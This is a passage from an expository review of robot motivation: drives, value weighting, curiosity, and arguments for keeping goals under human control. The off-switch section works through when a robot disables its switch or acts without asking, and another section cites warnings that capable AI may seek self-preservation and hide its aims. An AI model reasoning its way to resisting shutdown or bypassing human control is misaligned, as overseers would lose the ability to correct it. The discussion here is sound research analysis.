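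Working all this out for every possible goal would take time and delay tasks such as clearing the stairs. Beaudoin and Sloman assume that an agent cannot assess and plan for many goals at once, so they add a filter that limits which goals it considers. Each new goal gets a quick, rough score, called its insistence, for how important and urgent it seems. The agent considers the goal only if its score exceeds a threshold, which can rise while the agent is busy with something important so that trivial matters don't distract it. Because the score is rough, the filter will sometimes let through a false alarm or block an important goal.

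To study this, they designed a nursery of robot babies under the care of a robot nursemaid, an immobile machine outside the nursery that sends instructions to simple robot nannies. The babies can fall into ditches, run out of charge or become ill, and they start hitting one another if too many are in the same area. The nannies report more problems than the nursemaid can respond to. These problems all concern other agents' needs, since the nursemaid's role is to look after as many babies as possible. Beaudoin was still writing the program when the paper appeared, so the paper describes what such a machine would have to handle but has no results on how well one did.

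Morignot and Hayes-Roth, in *Why does an Agent Act*, tried a simpler scheme in 1995 on a wheeled office robot and its simulation. They gave the robot five motivations, adapted from the psychologist Abraham Maslow's account of human needs: keeping its battery charged, staying safe, achieving other agents' goals, achieving its own, and exploring unknown areas. To score each possible next step, the program multiplies three numbers for each motivation: the motivation's weight, the current strength of the need, and the relevance of the step's goal to that need. It then adds the results.

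Adding an action's scores across motivations favours actions that serve more than one motivation. Suppose all the weights are 1, the need for charge is 0.7 and the need to help others is 0.5. Going to recharge scores 0.7, and delivering a book scores 0.5. A delivery route that passes an electrical outlet is fully relevant to both needs, so it scores 1.2, more than either action alone.

The robot can also interrupt its own plan. In one of Morignot and Hayes-Roth's scenarios, it is asked to take a book to a colleague and then to make five copies of a paper, and it combines the two errands into one longer plan. Partway through, its need for charge passes a threshold. Neither errand would help with that, so it creates a new goal and goes to the nearest outlet, then resumes the original plan and delivers the book and the copies. The same scoring decides among all its goals, and the robot remembers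 what it was doing, so this is more than a rule that sends a robot to its charger at 20%. But Morignot and Hayes-Roth describe these scenarios as early experiments and report no measurements of how well the robot performed.

### Maggie and other robots with drives

Researchers at Carlos III University of Madrid went further with Maggie, a wheeled social robot with arms, a movable head and a touch screen on its chest. Castro-González, Malfaz and Salichs (2011), in *Learning the Selection of Actions for an Autonomous Social Robot*, gave it three drives, for energy, entertainment and quiet. The drive for entertainment, which they call boredom, is a number that rises steadily until the robot dances. Each drive feeds a motivation, whose strength also depends on what is nearby:

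motivation = drive + external stimulus, if the drive has reached its activation level

motivation = 0, if it hasn't

The strongest motivation becomes the dominant one. The activation level was 10 for all three, and music was a stimulus that could add 2 points to the motivation to have fun. Suppose the drive for energy is 12 and boredom is 11. In a silent room, the robot's dominant motivation is to recharge. If music is playing, the motivation to have fun rises to 13 and becomes dominant. But if boredom is only 9, it stays below the activation level and the music makes no difference. The researchers compare the effect of music to people eating because food is in front of them, although the activation level means that food would not tempt somebody who was completely full.

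The dominant motivation doesn't tell Maggie what to do. The robot has to learn that by trial and error, using changes in its wellbeing as the reward:

wellbeing = ideal wellbeing − the weighted sum of the drives

The program lists the actions possible with each object but not their effects. Over a six-hour session, Maggie learned that if it was bored and far from the CD player, it should go to the player, start a CD and dance. Only dancing reduced boredom, but the other steps became valuable because they made dancing possible.

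While learning, Maggie spent 55% of its time with its wellbeing in a range that the researchers considered good. Once it was using what it had learned, the figure was 69%. Average wellbeing rose only from 10.3 to 11.1, with an ideal of 20. The improvement is real but modest, and the comparison is with a period when the robot chose its actions more or less at random. The setup had only three drives and three objects, and a programmer could have written the same behaviour as a few rules. The result is interesting because Maggie learned the behaviour without anyone writing those rules.

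In a longer experiment, reported in *Learning Behaviors by an Autonomous Social Robot with Motivations*, Castro-González, Malfaz and colleagues gave Maggie a fourth drive, for company. People could satisfy this need by stroking or complimenting the robot, and make it worse by hitting or insulting it. Maggie carried out about 700 actions over more than seven hours, spread across two days. When its need for company was dominant and nobody was there, it learned to stay where it was and do nothing, a behavior that a programmer might not have written. People had tended to keep away while it was moving around or dancing, and to approach when it was still.

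*A Bio-Inspired Dopamine Model for Robots with Autonomous Decision-Making* describes a similar system in Mini, another physical social robot. Mini's wellbeing started at 50 out of 100, rose to around 90, and stayed there for most of a run of 300 time steps. It could not reach 100 because Mini, like any robot with several needs and one body, can work on only one deficit at a time while the others grow.

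*Human-Robot Mutual Learning through Affective-Linguistic Interaction and Differential Outcomes Training* (Heikkinen, Silvennoinen and colleagues, 2024) uses a simpler rule with a simulated version of Reachy, a robot with arms and movable antennae. Reachy has three needs, thirst, hunger and curiosity, and acts on the one with the largest shortfall. Each need's level starts at a target of 0.5 and decays at its own rate until a person provides the right object. After five time steps without any objects, the formula gives shortfalls of about 0.23 for curiosity, 0.20 for thirst and 0.17 for hunger, so Reachy would ask for its teddy. It asks by babbling one of three nonsense words. The person has to work out which word means the teddy, the cookie or the drink, while Reachy learns which word gets it what it needs.

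The 28 participants did better when Reachy responded to each correct object with a distinct gesture than when it chose gestures at random. Judging by the rewards in the final trials (+1 for a correct object, −1 for a wrong one), people chose correctly about 65 to 74% of the time with distinct gestures and 59 to 63% with random ones. These figures are evidence that a robot can communicate its needs to people. They provide little evidence about whether the largest shortfall was the right one to act on, because the experiment had no outside measure of which need mattered most.

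Drives have also worked on a physical robot that used a more demanding form of learning. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin cite the 2024 study *Synthesising integrated robot behaviour through reinforcement learning for homeostasis*, by Yoshida, Kanazawa and Kuniyoshi, as showing that rewarding a robot for reducing its drives is robust enough for real-world systems.

### Weighing values with a language model

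Boredom and battery charge are easy to represent as counters, but it is much less obvious how to represent achievement or taking good care of a home that way. *Bridging Values and Behavior* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, April 2026) introduced ValuePlanner, a system for simulated household agents, which uses a language model to handle these harder cases.

The agent has seven values, which the researchers adapted from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values. Two concern security, one for the agent's own body and one for its surroundings. The others are pleasure, stimulation, achievement, stewardship of the home, and enrichment, which means getting something out of everyday rituals such as tidying up before relaxing. Each agent's persona is a list of seven weights, one for each value. The total value of an evening is the sum of the gains in each value from everything the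 agent does, with each gain multiplied by that value's weight.

A language model generates a list of subgoals predicted to produce a high total. A second step, also run by a language model, checks the list for problems and returns it for revision up to four times. A conventional planning program then looks for a sequence of actions that would achieve each subgoal. If it finds that none exists, the language model has to correct the subgoal. After each success, the model reviews the remaining subgoals and can combine them, for example by having the agent take out the milk while it is already at the fridge.

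The agent's current state can change its priorities even though its weights stay the same. An agent with an achiever's persona worked towards its goals straight away if rested, but slept first if exhausted. When the researchers kept the state the same and changed the persona, a pleasure-seeking agent relaxed and one that valued stewardship cleaned.

Zhang and colleagues tested ValuePlanner in ten scenarios, combining five personas with two starting conditions. It achieved an average value gain of 17.1, against 11.9 for the best of four alternatives, and used a wider variety of actions. But it did no better at following its persona. When a language model inferred each agent's priorities from its behaviour, ValuePlanner scored 0.80 for agreement with the real priorities, and the alternatives scored between 0.75 and 0.81.

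Most of the improvement also seems to come from revising the plan. Without the critic, ValuePlanner's value gain was 12.4, barely above the best alternative. Letting the agent reconsider its list after each success reduced the score from 18.3 to 17.1, although it led to fewer failed actions and, according to the paper, made the agent's behaviour more coherent.

A language model calculated the value gains too. This is a weakness, because an agent whose plans come from one language model may do things that another language model scores highly. Zhang and colleagues checked the scores by showing pairs of action sequences to 13 people, whose preferences correlated strongly with the model's scores. In a separate check, people who watched ValuePlanner's behaviour guessed its priorities better than chance. These checks make the scores more believable, but they don't show that anyone would want to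 live with the agent. The simulated home had no other people in it, so the researchers merged care for others into looking after the home, and none of the ten scenarios included a child on the stairs.

### Dithering, neglected needs and the choice of weights

The simplest rule, which is to work on whatever has the largest shortfall, fails badly when two shortfalls are nearly equal. Suppose that charge and tidiness are both at 0.5 and a minute of work on either adds 0.01. After a minute of tidying, charge has the larger shortfall, so the robot walks to its charger. After about two minutes there, tidiness has the larger shortfall, so it walks back. The robot spends much of its time walking back and forth, which drains its battery.

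One remedy is to make the robot finish what it starts. Maggie's charging action continues until the battery is full, and a drive that Maggie has satisfied takes a while to start rising again. Another is to let the robot switch only when a rival activity is worth, say, 0.05 more than the current one. Either remedy can go too far. A robot that has to fill its battery before doing anything else will stay plugged in while a child climbs towards the toy, so it also needs a way for urgent events to interrupt it. Beaudoin and Sloman make the same point about people, who can't function if everything interrupts them but sometimes have to let their attention shift.

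Needs that grow slowly have the opposite problem, because they may rarely become dominant. Maggie's need for quiet grew more slowly than its others. In one session of 400 actions, other motivations stayed dominant for two periods of roughly an hour and a half each, during which the robot learned nothing about how to satisfy its need for quiet. The researchers solved this by raising the drive behind the least frequent motivation to its maximum every 15 actions. This worked for training, but it makes the robot respond to a need that isn't actually urgent, and a family would probably not want that every 15 actions at home.

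A fast-growing need can determine what a robot does even when no need is pressing. When Maggie had no dominant motivation, it tended to turn on the music and dance, and the researchers write that it gave the impression of a "dance-aholic" robot. Dancing had almost always earned a reward because boredom grew quickly, dancing didn't depend on anyone else, and the actions involved were short. Maggie danced so much because its designers had made boredom the fastest-growing drive, wanting a social robot to seek out activities that might involve people.

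Limits on the drives can also cause neglect. Maggie's designers capped each drive so that a need the robot couldn't meet wouldn't grow forever, and they gave energy the highest cap. But if the charger broke, the energy drive could stay at its cap and outrank every other need until the charger was fixed, even though the robot could do nothing about it.

The weights are the hardest numbers to choose. In the second row of the table above, with the battery at 30% and the house fairly tidy, the robot should charge. If the designer multiplies the squared shortfall in tidiness by a weight of 7, however, charging scores 0.15 and tidying scores 0.18, so the robot tidies. The robot's choice changes at a weight of 6. The formula can't determine whether 5 or 7 is correct. The designer makes a similar choice, perhaps without noticing, when deciding how to measure tidiness. If 0.4 had meant that 40% of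 the floor was clear, the same room might have measured 0.9.

The designer also has to decide how much the robot's own condition counts against its work. Candia-Rivera's formula multiplies a penalty for poor internal condition by a weight that the designer selects, then subtracts the result from the reward for the task. He suggests that this could prevent success at a task from making up for serious internal damage, but subtraction alone can't guarantee that. If folding a towel earns 10 points and an overheating motor takes away 3, the robot would keep folding. The designer would need a penalty that grows without limit, or a separate rule that stops the robot when the motor gets too hot.

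Beaudoin and Sloman doubt that weights are always the right tool. A person may be able to say which of two meals is healthier and which of two evenings is better for a friendship, without a common scale for comparing health with friendship. People also act on reasons that don't look like quantities. An administrator on a committee who refuses to tolerate unfair discrimination will oppose a discriminatory proposal without calculating how bad it is. This refusal is more naturally described as a rule than as an infinite weight. A household robot could also have a rule, such as never leaving anything on the stairs while the child is awake.

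Morignot and Hayes-Roth let the robot adjust its own weights. In a building with few electrical outlets, for instance, it could give more weight to its battery so that it uses every outlet it passes. They acknowledge that a robot following its own motivations always does the right thing from its own point of view, but that this doesn't guarantee that it will perform well in a different environment. To find out whether one set of weights is better than another, they would need a criterion independent of the robot's motivations, and their early experiments didn't include one.

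## The case for leaving goals to people

Researchers who want people to set a robot's goals judge the robot by whether it does what its owner wants, which gives them the independent criterion that Morignot and Hayes-Roth lacked. Their reasons for leaving goals to people concern usefulness, responsibility, what we might come to owe a machine, and safety. They don't want robots to be stupid, and at least one of them, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson, accepts that an autonomous robot has motivations inside it, as long as people choose them.

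### Asking is often cheaper than guessing

Paolo Dario (2001), in *Who Wants a Nosy Butler?*, argued that robots working close to people usually need to cooperate with them more than they need autonomy. His example is a robot trying to recognise its owner's favourite drink. The owner could make the job easier and safer by confirming that the object is a bottle. Dario also wrote that his group had found people less willing to accept personal robots that act autonomously, especially at home, though he gave no figures.

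The robot should ask when guessing would waste more time, on average, than the question takes. If fetching the wrong drink wastes two minutes, a robot that is 80% sure of its guess will waste an average of 24 seconds by guessing, so a five-second question is worth asking. If it is 99% sure, guessing wastes only about one second on average, so it should guess.

Dario's example suited 2001. In the same collection of short essays, Rodney Brooks of MIT complained that no robot could reliably tell a cell phone from a wallet. Robots are now much better at naming objects, but a camera still can't show whether the owner wants the bottle now or is saving it for guests. Asking also takes longer for some robots than for others. Pete Bonasso, who worked on space robots at NASA, compared communicating with a deep-space probe to sending letters. A probe that has to wait that long for an answer should guess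 more often than a robot whose owner is in the next room.

Robin Murphy, who studied robots for searching collapsed buildings, had a different practical reason to treat robots as tools. One approach was to make the robot resemble a rescue dog, with one or two handlers who bond with it. But too few specialists were certified to enter collapsed buildings, so Murphy wanted robots that less specialised workers could operate. These workers might get 30 minutes of training on a tool every few months, and ten people might use the same robot in a day, so they wouldn't have time to get to know a robot's personality.

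These are good reasons to make robots easy to direct, but they don't settle how robots should work internally. Murphy thought a robot needs intelligence whether people treat it as a tool or as a colleague, and that robots may have to be "much smarter to appear comfortably dumb." A rescue robot could track its own need for charge and warn its operator when to turn back, and the operator could still treat it as a tool. Dario himself wanted robots that learn their users' preferences. The best assistants anticipate needs, as Connell pointed out, but they can still offer help and wait for an answer.

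### Someone has to answer for the robot

In *Robots Should Be Slaves*, Bryson (2010) uses "slaves" to mean servants we own, and she argues that a robot can be a servant without being a person. People design, make, own and operate robots, and they determine a robot's goals, even when indirectly, by deciding how it will learn. She therefore argues that responsibility should work as it does for other tools. If a tool causes damage, the operator is normally at fault, or the manufacturer if the tool was badly made.

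She worries that companies and governments will use a robot's apparent independence to avoid blame. She sees a mild version of this at unstaffed railway stations. The ticket machine may work in more languages than a clerk would, but when an early Sunday train fails to stop, nobody is there to apologise or arrange a taxi to the airport. A household robot that breaks a vase while tidying unprompted could leave a similar gap in responsibility if the maker says the robot chose to tidy and the family says they never asked it to.

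Bryson grants that an autonomous robot has, by definition, its own internal motivational structure, but adds that we choose those motivations, so the robot's goals all derive from ours. Luck and d'Inverno would still call those goals the robot's own, but this is largely a disagreement about the word "own", and the same machine could fit both views.

A group of British researchers turned similar ideas into rules at a meeting in 2010 and later published them formally in *Principles of robotics* (Boden, Bryson and colleagues, 2017). Its first author, Margaret Boden, also argued that nothing matters to a computer. The rules are often called the EPSRC principles, after the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, which helped to organise the meeting. One principle makes humans, not robots, the responsible agents, and the commentary describes robots as tools for achieving goals that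 humans specify. Another requires that anyone be able to find out who is responsible for a robot, and the group suggested a register like the one Britain keeps for cars.

The principles also address robots that seem to need things. Boden and colleagues feared that a manufacturer could wait until someone was attached to a robot toy and then claim that the toy had needs or desires that cost money to satisfy. They wanted owners to be able to find out what the machine really is. A family whose robot says it needs a more expensive charger should be able to learn whether the old one works just as well.

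In *EPSRC principles of robotics*, a commentary on the rules, Boddington (2017) suggests that it may be unrealistic to name one responsible person. When a machine takes over part of someone's job, that person's responsibilities may pass to a colleague or get lost. Boddington imagines a hospital robot that helps patients to drink without spilling anything or scalding anyone. Because the patients drink more, some wet the bed, and staff may fit catheters that leave them with lasting incontinence. Others fall on the way to the toilet. The robot has done what it was designed to do, and the harm arises from how the ward works as a whole. The hospital could not find out who should have foreseen this harm by looking up the robot's owner in a register.

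Bryson's own later paper, *Patiency Is Not a Virtue* (2016), offers a more direct reply. It notes that if our dog or our car kills a child, we are not guilty of murder, but we can be guilty of negligence or manslaughter. Dogs have motivations of their own, and their owners can still be held responsible for what they do. The responsibility argument therefore requires an accountable person, but it doesn't rule out a robot with motivations. It does give manufacturers a reason to avoid motivations whose effects they can't predict, since Bryson holds designers responsible even for behaviour they didn't expect.

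### Robots that we would owe something

A moral patient is something we can wrong, such as a dog. Bryson argues that people who ask whether robots are moral patients overlook a choice we don't have with animals, which is what kind of robot to build. We can avoid making a robot that could suffer, rather than work out what we would owe it. She would build robots that don't compete with us for resources, long for higher status, or fear injury or humiliation.

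*Robots Should Be Slaves* recommends that manufacturers mass-produce robot bodies and continuously back up each robot's memories somewhere else. Then, if a house burns down, nobody should hesitate between saving a person and saving the robot, because the family can load its memories into a new body. The robot's designer can also make it treat a blocked goal as a planning problem instead of a source of distress.

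Bryson wants a robot to have as little at stake as possible, which is close to the opposite of Man and Damasio's proposal for vulnerable robots. If Man and Damasio are right, her robot could not care about anything, but she would presumably consider that a success.

The argument is much weaker against the robots with drives that researchers have built. Maggie's boredom, for example, was only a number, and there is no particular reason to think that a high value was unpleasant. Bryson herself observes that many AI systems already act on their own initiative without suffering. She objects to motivations that involve suffering, so a simple need for charge could be acceptable by her standard.

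Bryson sees no evidence so far that we must copy biology, including pain and social striving, to get the intelligence we want. If such evidence appeared, she would want society to stop and decide how much moral standing to allow machines in return for their benefits. A related objection is harder for her to answer. If some jobs require intelligence like ours, and such intelligence is enough to make something a moral patient, then leaving out pain and ambition would not free us of obligations to a robot that could do those jobs.

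Some writers on moral status conclude that giving menial work to robots with ethical significance similar to ours would be wrong, because it would be a new form of slavery. Petersen reports this view but does not share it, although he thinks people could build artificial persons with full ethical standing. Bryson could accept the conclusion and treat it as another reason not to build such robots.

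According to Bryson, the philosopher Daniel Dennett thought we should grant the rights of an agent to anything we understand best by treating it as acting intentionally, because wrongly dismissing a sentient being would be so serious. Bryson replies that this generosity has drawbacks too, because people have limited time and attention, and giving them to a machine leaves less for one another. She mentions fatal car accidents involving drivers distracted by tamagotchi, electronic pets that needed regular care.

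She also says that we can stay agnostic about whether AI has conscious experiences, because we can avoid building motivation systems that include suffering. That seems hasty, because someone who doesn't know what produces suffering can't be sure of having left it out. The backups don't solve this problem either, since restoring a robot from one would not undo any suffering it had already experienced.

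### Why a robot might resist being switched off

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies when a robot has reason to let a person stop it. It begins with a remark by co-author Stuart Russell, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." Being switched off can be a problem for a robot with any goal, even if it has no survival instinct, because it usually can't achieve that goal while it is off.

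In their game, the robot is considering an action and moves first. It can act at once and bypass the person's control, for instance by disabling its off switch. It can switch itself off. Or it can propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's goal is to do whatever is best for the person, but it isn't certain what that is.

For example, suppose the family's robot is considering clearing a jigsaw puzzle off the kitchen table. Clearing it is worth +10 to the family if they have finished with it and −10 if they haven't. The robot estimates a 60% chance that they have finished.

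| Robot's choice | Family has finished (60%) | Family hasn't finished (40%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear the puzzle at once | +10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Propose it and wait | +10 | 0 | 6 |

If the parent judges correctly and asking has no downside, waiting is best, because the parent will stop the robot whenever clearing the puzzle would be a mistake and let it proceed otherwise. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that, with a perfectly rational person, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is better whenever the robot is unsure whether the action would be good or bad.

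A motivation of the robot's own can change this. As an illustration, which is not part of the original game, suppose that the robot gets a private benefit *b* from staying on. If it clears the puzzle at once, it certainly stays on. If it waits, it stays on only in the 60% of cases where the parent approves. The values become:

clear at once = 2 + *b*

propose and wait = 6 + 0.6*b*

The robot stops deferring once *b* is greater than 10, the size of the harm it would do by clearing an unfinished puzzle. This is because waiting makes a difference only when the parent would say no, and in those cases the robot avoids a loss of 10 for the family but gives up *b* for itself. The threshold therefore doesn't depend on how confident the robot is that the family has finished, provided it has some doubt.

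Even a weak preference for staying on would therefore cause trouble, though mostly over small matters. If *b* were 3, the robot would still let a parent save the puzzle, but it would resist being stopped from making a mistake that harmed the family by only 2. Designers could try to remove *b* by making the robot indifferent to being switched off. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, earlier researchers tried this but at best got a robot indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off. Such a robot would have no positive reason to leave the switch alone.

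The game also shows a weakness in the safety argument, because a robot with no interests of its own can resist too. Suppose that *b* is zero but the robot is certain that the puzzle should be cleared away. Clearing it at once is worth 10. If the robot expects the parent to refuse by mistake one time in ten, waiting is worth only 9, so it clears the puzzle without waiting. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot's incentive to defer depends on its uncertainty about what people want and on people's ability to choose well for themselves. A robot that is sure of its goal lacks that uncertainty, whether the goal is its own or was given to it by its owner.

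### When people judge badly or know too little

People aren't perfectly rational. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that it would be irresponsible for a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool to offer the child an off switch. In the puzzle example with no private benefit, waiting is worth 6 − 10*e* if the parent gives the wrong answer in a fraction *e* of cases, so it beats acting at once only if the parent is wrong less than 40% of the time. For a robot that is 95% sure that the family has finished, the limit falls to 5%, so a confident robot would stop deferring to people who are usually right.

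Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a more realistic model of error, in which people are more likely to choose wrongly when little depends on the choice. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the results to any beliefs the robot might have and any pattern of human irrationality, on the ground that the original assumptions are typically unrealistic. Designers can't fix the problem by making robots as uncertain as possible. A robot with no idea what its owner wants would defer readily, but it would be useless because it couldn't tell which actions were worth proposing.

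Even perfect rationality isn't enough if the person and the robot know different things. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, describe an assistant that has some code for deleting files. The code works on either the old or the new version of the user's operating system. Only the user knows which version the computer has, and only the assistant knows which version the code suits. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

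| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | +3 | −5 |
| New system | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits for permission, the user's best policy is to say yes on a new system and no on an old one, which gives an average result of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs old code without asking and waits for permission only when it has new code. This works better because old code does little harm on the wrong system, while new code can crash an old computer.

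An obvious remedy is for the assistant to tell the user which code it has. Garber and colleagues prove that if the assistant can communicate everything it has observed, the user can safely make every decision. But they also show that limited communication, or giving the user more information, can make the best assistant defer less. A household robot that can describe what it sees on the stairs is therefore easier to leave under a parent's control, although a few vague messages may not help.

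### How far the safety argument reaches

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) worry about machines much more capable than a robot that tidies. They expect self-preservation to emerge because it helps with almost any goal. A system with the goal of avoiding shutdown might hide its aims until it could act on them, and they cite experiments in which AI models used deception to achieve a goal. They also warn that well-meaning people could build in self-preservation deliberately because they want a more human-like companion, a warning that applies directly to proposals for robots with a will to survive.

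Bengio and colleagues propose an alternative called Scientist AI, which would explain the world and estimate probabilities without pursuing goals. It could check another system's proposed actions and block any that were too likely to cause harm. In a home, it might stop a robot from leaving a ladder near a child, but it would never send the robot to the stairs, because it has no goals of its own. They acknowledge that someone could turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking it how to achieve an aim, carrying out its answers and reporting the results back to it.

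Narrowing what a system knows, what it can do and how far ahead it can plan could also reduce the risk. A robot that can only tidy one house and plans a few minutes ahead is much less worrying than a general-purpose agent with internet access, whether or not the robot is motivated to keep itself charged. Many household robots now rely on general-purpose models, though, so designers can't assume that a robot with a narrow job has narrow knowledge.

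Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, argue that risks to people grow as users hand over more control. They rank AI agents on five levels. At the lowest, a model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At higher levels, the model chooses which tools to use and whether to keep going. At the highest, it writes and runs new code beyond limits that people set in advance. Mitchell and colleagues find no clear benefit in agents at this level. They prefer systems that leave people some control, and cite a 1980 false alarm in which American computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. People discovered the error by comparing warning systems.

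Mitchell and colleagues' conclusion is about control and has little to do with motivation. The computers in 1980 had no motivations. A robot that writes and runs its own code to put away the dishes could reach the top level of autonomy while doing exactly what its owner asked, but a robot with a built-in need for charge and a fixed program would not reach it. Mitchell and colleagues based their analysis on research, product descriptions, surveys and news reports, and did not measure how often agents at each level cause harm.

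Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025) describe three levels of autonomy in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*. A system at the first level achieves objectives that people set, one at the second adapts to changes around it, and one at the third develops its own objectives. They fear that a system could replace the goal people gave it with one that harms humanity. But they define full autonomy as the third level without responsible human oversight, so their objection to full autonomy doesn't rule out a robot that forms its own goals while a person supervises it.

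### When the instructions run out

All four arguments assume that people can tell a robot what they want, or at least answer when it asks. Several of their supporters doubt that this is always possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that no one can write a reward in advance that produces the right behaviour in every situation. Boden and colleagues ask how a robot could obey every order when even people get confused about what instructions mean.

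Boddington gives a good example of how much a description can leave out. Someone told only that they are going to an outdoor picnic on a hot day might sensibly arrive in swimwear and sunscreen. If the picnic is a televised diplomatic event at the White House, they have made a serious mistake, even though everything they were told was true. A robot told to clear up after dinner may know just as little about what matters that evening.

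The off-switch game doesn't help with this, because it begins when the robot already has an action in mind. Before the family's robot can ask whether to move the toy on the stairs, it has to notice the toy and decide it is worth mentioning ahead of the dishes. The parents can't give the order if they don't know the toy is there. A robot that never ranks activities unprompted will therefore leave the toy on the stairs, however willing it is to accept correction.

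People who want to set the goals could reply that parents can give a standing order to keep the stairs clear. That would deal with the toy, but the next hazard might be a pan handle sticking out over the edge of the cooker. An order to keep everyone safe covers both cases, though it leaves the robot to work out what safety requires and how urgent it is. The robot then has to rank activities by itself, using a standard that still comes from the parents. This is roughly the arrangement Baldassarre and colleagues have in mind when they give robots a purpose.

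A general order can also conflict with a specific one. If a parent has told the robot to finish the dishes first and a child then heads for the stairs, the robot has to decide whether that instruction still applies. In *The Burden of Embodied Autonomy*, Scheutz and Crowell tested a robot that put its team's mission ahead of its orders when time was running out. Their five participants disagreed about whether they preferred it to an obedient one.

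## Robots that choose their own goals within a purpose people set

A robot with a standing order to keep everyone safe still has to learn what that involves in a particular house. Researchers who study open-ended learning want robots to discover many of their goals themselves. Their most developed method is curiosity, a form of intrinsic motivation. A curious robot isn't necessarily useful, so some researchers combine curiosity with a purpose that people set.

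### Curiosity as a source of goals

Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner observe in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development* (2007) that infants often ignore the toys adults choose for them and play with keys or magazines instead. Nobody rewards them for this, but the skills they pick up may help later with unforeseen problems. Oudeyer and colleagues wanted robots to have similar internal rewards, partly because a robot that learns throughout its life may need thousands of skills, and writing a separate reward for each would be impractical.

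Designers have tried several rewards of this kind. A reward for novelty is high when what the robot senses differs from what it remembers. A reward for surprise is the size of the robot's error in predicting what will happen when it acts. A coin toss can therefore stay surprising long after it has stopped being novel. A reward for learning progress is how much the robot's errors have fallen. Some designers also reward competence, meaning improvement at reaching a particular goal.

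Surprise and learning progress can lead a robot to do very different things. Suppose a robot has spent some time watching static on an untuned television, opening and closing a kitchen drawer, and looking at a blank wall. Its average prediction errors are:

| Activity | Earlier error | Recent error | Learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: watching static | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.02 |
| B: moving the drawer | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
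| C: looking at the wall | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |

A robot that seeks surprise picks A, where it expects the largest error, and may stay there indefinitely because static never becomes predictable. A robot that seeks learning progress picks B. Once it has learned how the drawer moves, its error stops falling and it tries something else. Oudeyer and colleagues describe a more alarming case, in which a surprise-seeking robot keeps running into a wall at speed because it can't predict how it will bounce.

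A progress-seeking robot has to compare errors only within the same kind of activity. If it turned from the static to the wall, its error would drop from 0.48 to 0.05. That would look like far more progress than it made with the drawer, although it would have learned nothing. To avoid this, Oudeyer and colleagues had their robot group similar situations and measure progress separately in each group.

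The first test of the method used a simulated robot that could make sounds. Some frequencies had effects that were easy to predict, others had effects the robot could learn with practice, and the rest were unpredictable. At first, choosing actions at random worked better, because the progress-seeking robot spent its time on the easy sounds. After about 3,000 actions, it switched to the sounds whose effects it could learn with practice and spent 85% of its time on them. Across 100 repetitions, it learned those effects about 2.6 times faster than a robot that acted at random.

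Oudeyer and colleagues then put a Sony AIBO robot dog on a baby's play mat with one toy it could bite and another it could hit. The robot couldn't walk, but it could turn its head, crouch to bite and swing a leg. It could sense only whether an object was in view, in its mouth, or swinging in front of it. In the run they describe in detail, the robot began with random actions, then spent a while just looking around. Next it bit in all directions, then swung its leg at nothing in particular. Later it concentrated on looking around one of the toys, learned to bite the toy it could bite, and finally learned to hit the other.

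Nobody had programmed this sequence, and other runs seemed to go through similar stages. But the setup made the sequence easier to find. The robot had two numbers to adjust for looking, three for biting and four for hitting, so it went from simpler actions to more complicated ones. The toys also had visual tags and came to rest before each new action. Even with this help, a run took nearly a day.

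*A Comparative Study of Value Systems for Self-Motivated Exploration and Learning* (Merrick, 2010) compared four kinds of reward on a roughly crab-shaped Lego robot with two motors for its legs. One version rewarded novelty, another moderate novelty, which Merrick called interest, and a third competence. The fourth gave rewards at random. Each version ran five times for about half an hour.

The three motivated versions settled into repeated patterns of movement significantly more than the version with random rewards. But most of the patterns were only two or three actions long, such as lifting and lowering the legs, and no version learned to walk. With one variant of the interest reward, the robot never moved. This variant had no penalty for very familiar situations, so the robot's starting posture kept earning a tiny reward, which was better than the zero it expected from postures it hadn't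 tried.

Novelty worked at least as well as interest in this experiment, even though the robot's sensors were noisy and researchers had expected noise to distract a robot that seeks novelty. Merrick's explanation is that random readings don't recur consistently enough for a robot to learn to seek them out. That makes sense for a noisy sensor, but it may not apply to an untuned television, which a robot can return to at any time.

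More recent work has found ways to avoid the attraction to noise, but some other problems remain. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, recommends training a model to infer which action led from one observation to the next. The robot can then calculate novelty or surprise from the features this model uses, which mostly leave out things the robot can't affect, such as static. Belikov considers "camping on a toy" much harder to fix. In this failure, a robot finds something that is easy to control and has many possible states, such as a switch with many settings, and keeps playing with it.

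Belikov thinks that all rewards based on information are prone to this problem, and that changing the robot's reward probably can't solve it. A reward for information gained, for instance, is as high for the thousandth throw of a die as for the first, because each throw removes the same amount of uncertainty. A reward for learning progress should be less vulnerable to a simple switch, because the robot will eventually master it, but a toy with enough to learn about could still occupy the robot for a very long time.

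As a remedy, Belikov proposes limiting the robot's energy. As its battery runs down, the robot's movements become weaker and more erratic, so it has less control over the toy and a reason to recharge. Belikov suggests experiments to test this but reports no results. A flat battery would interrupt the game, but the robot could return to the same switch as soon as it had recharged. Limited energy also gives the robot no reason to prefer toys that are useful to its owners.

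### What a curious robot learns at home

Baldassarre and colleagues point out that most curious robots have learned in simple laboratories, where there is so little to learn that a robot will probably acquire whatever skills its users later ask for. A home offers practically endless things to learn, so a robot could spend weeks studying how curtains fall instead of learning to wash dishes, as the family wants.

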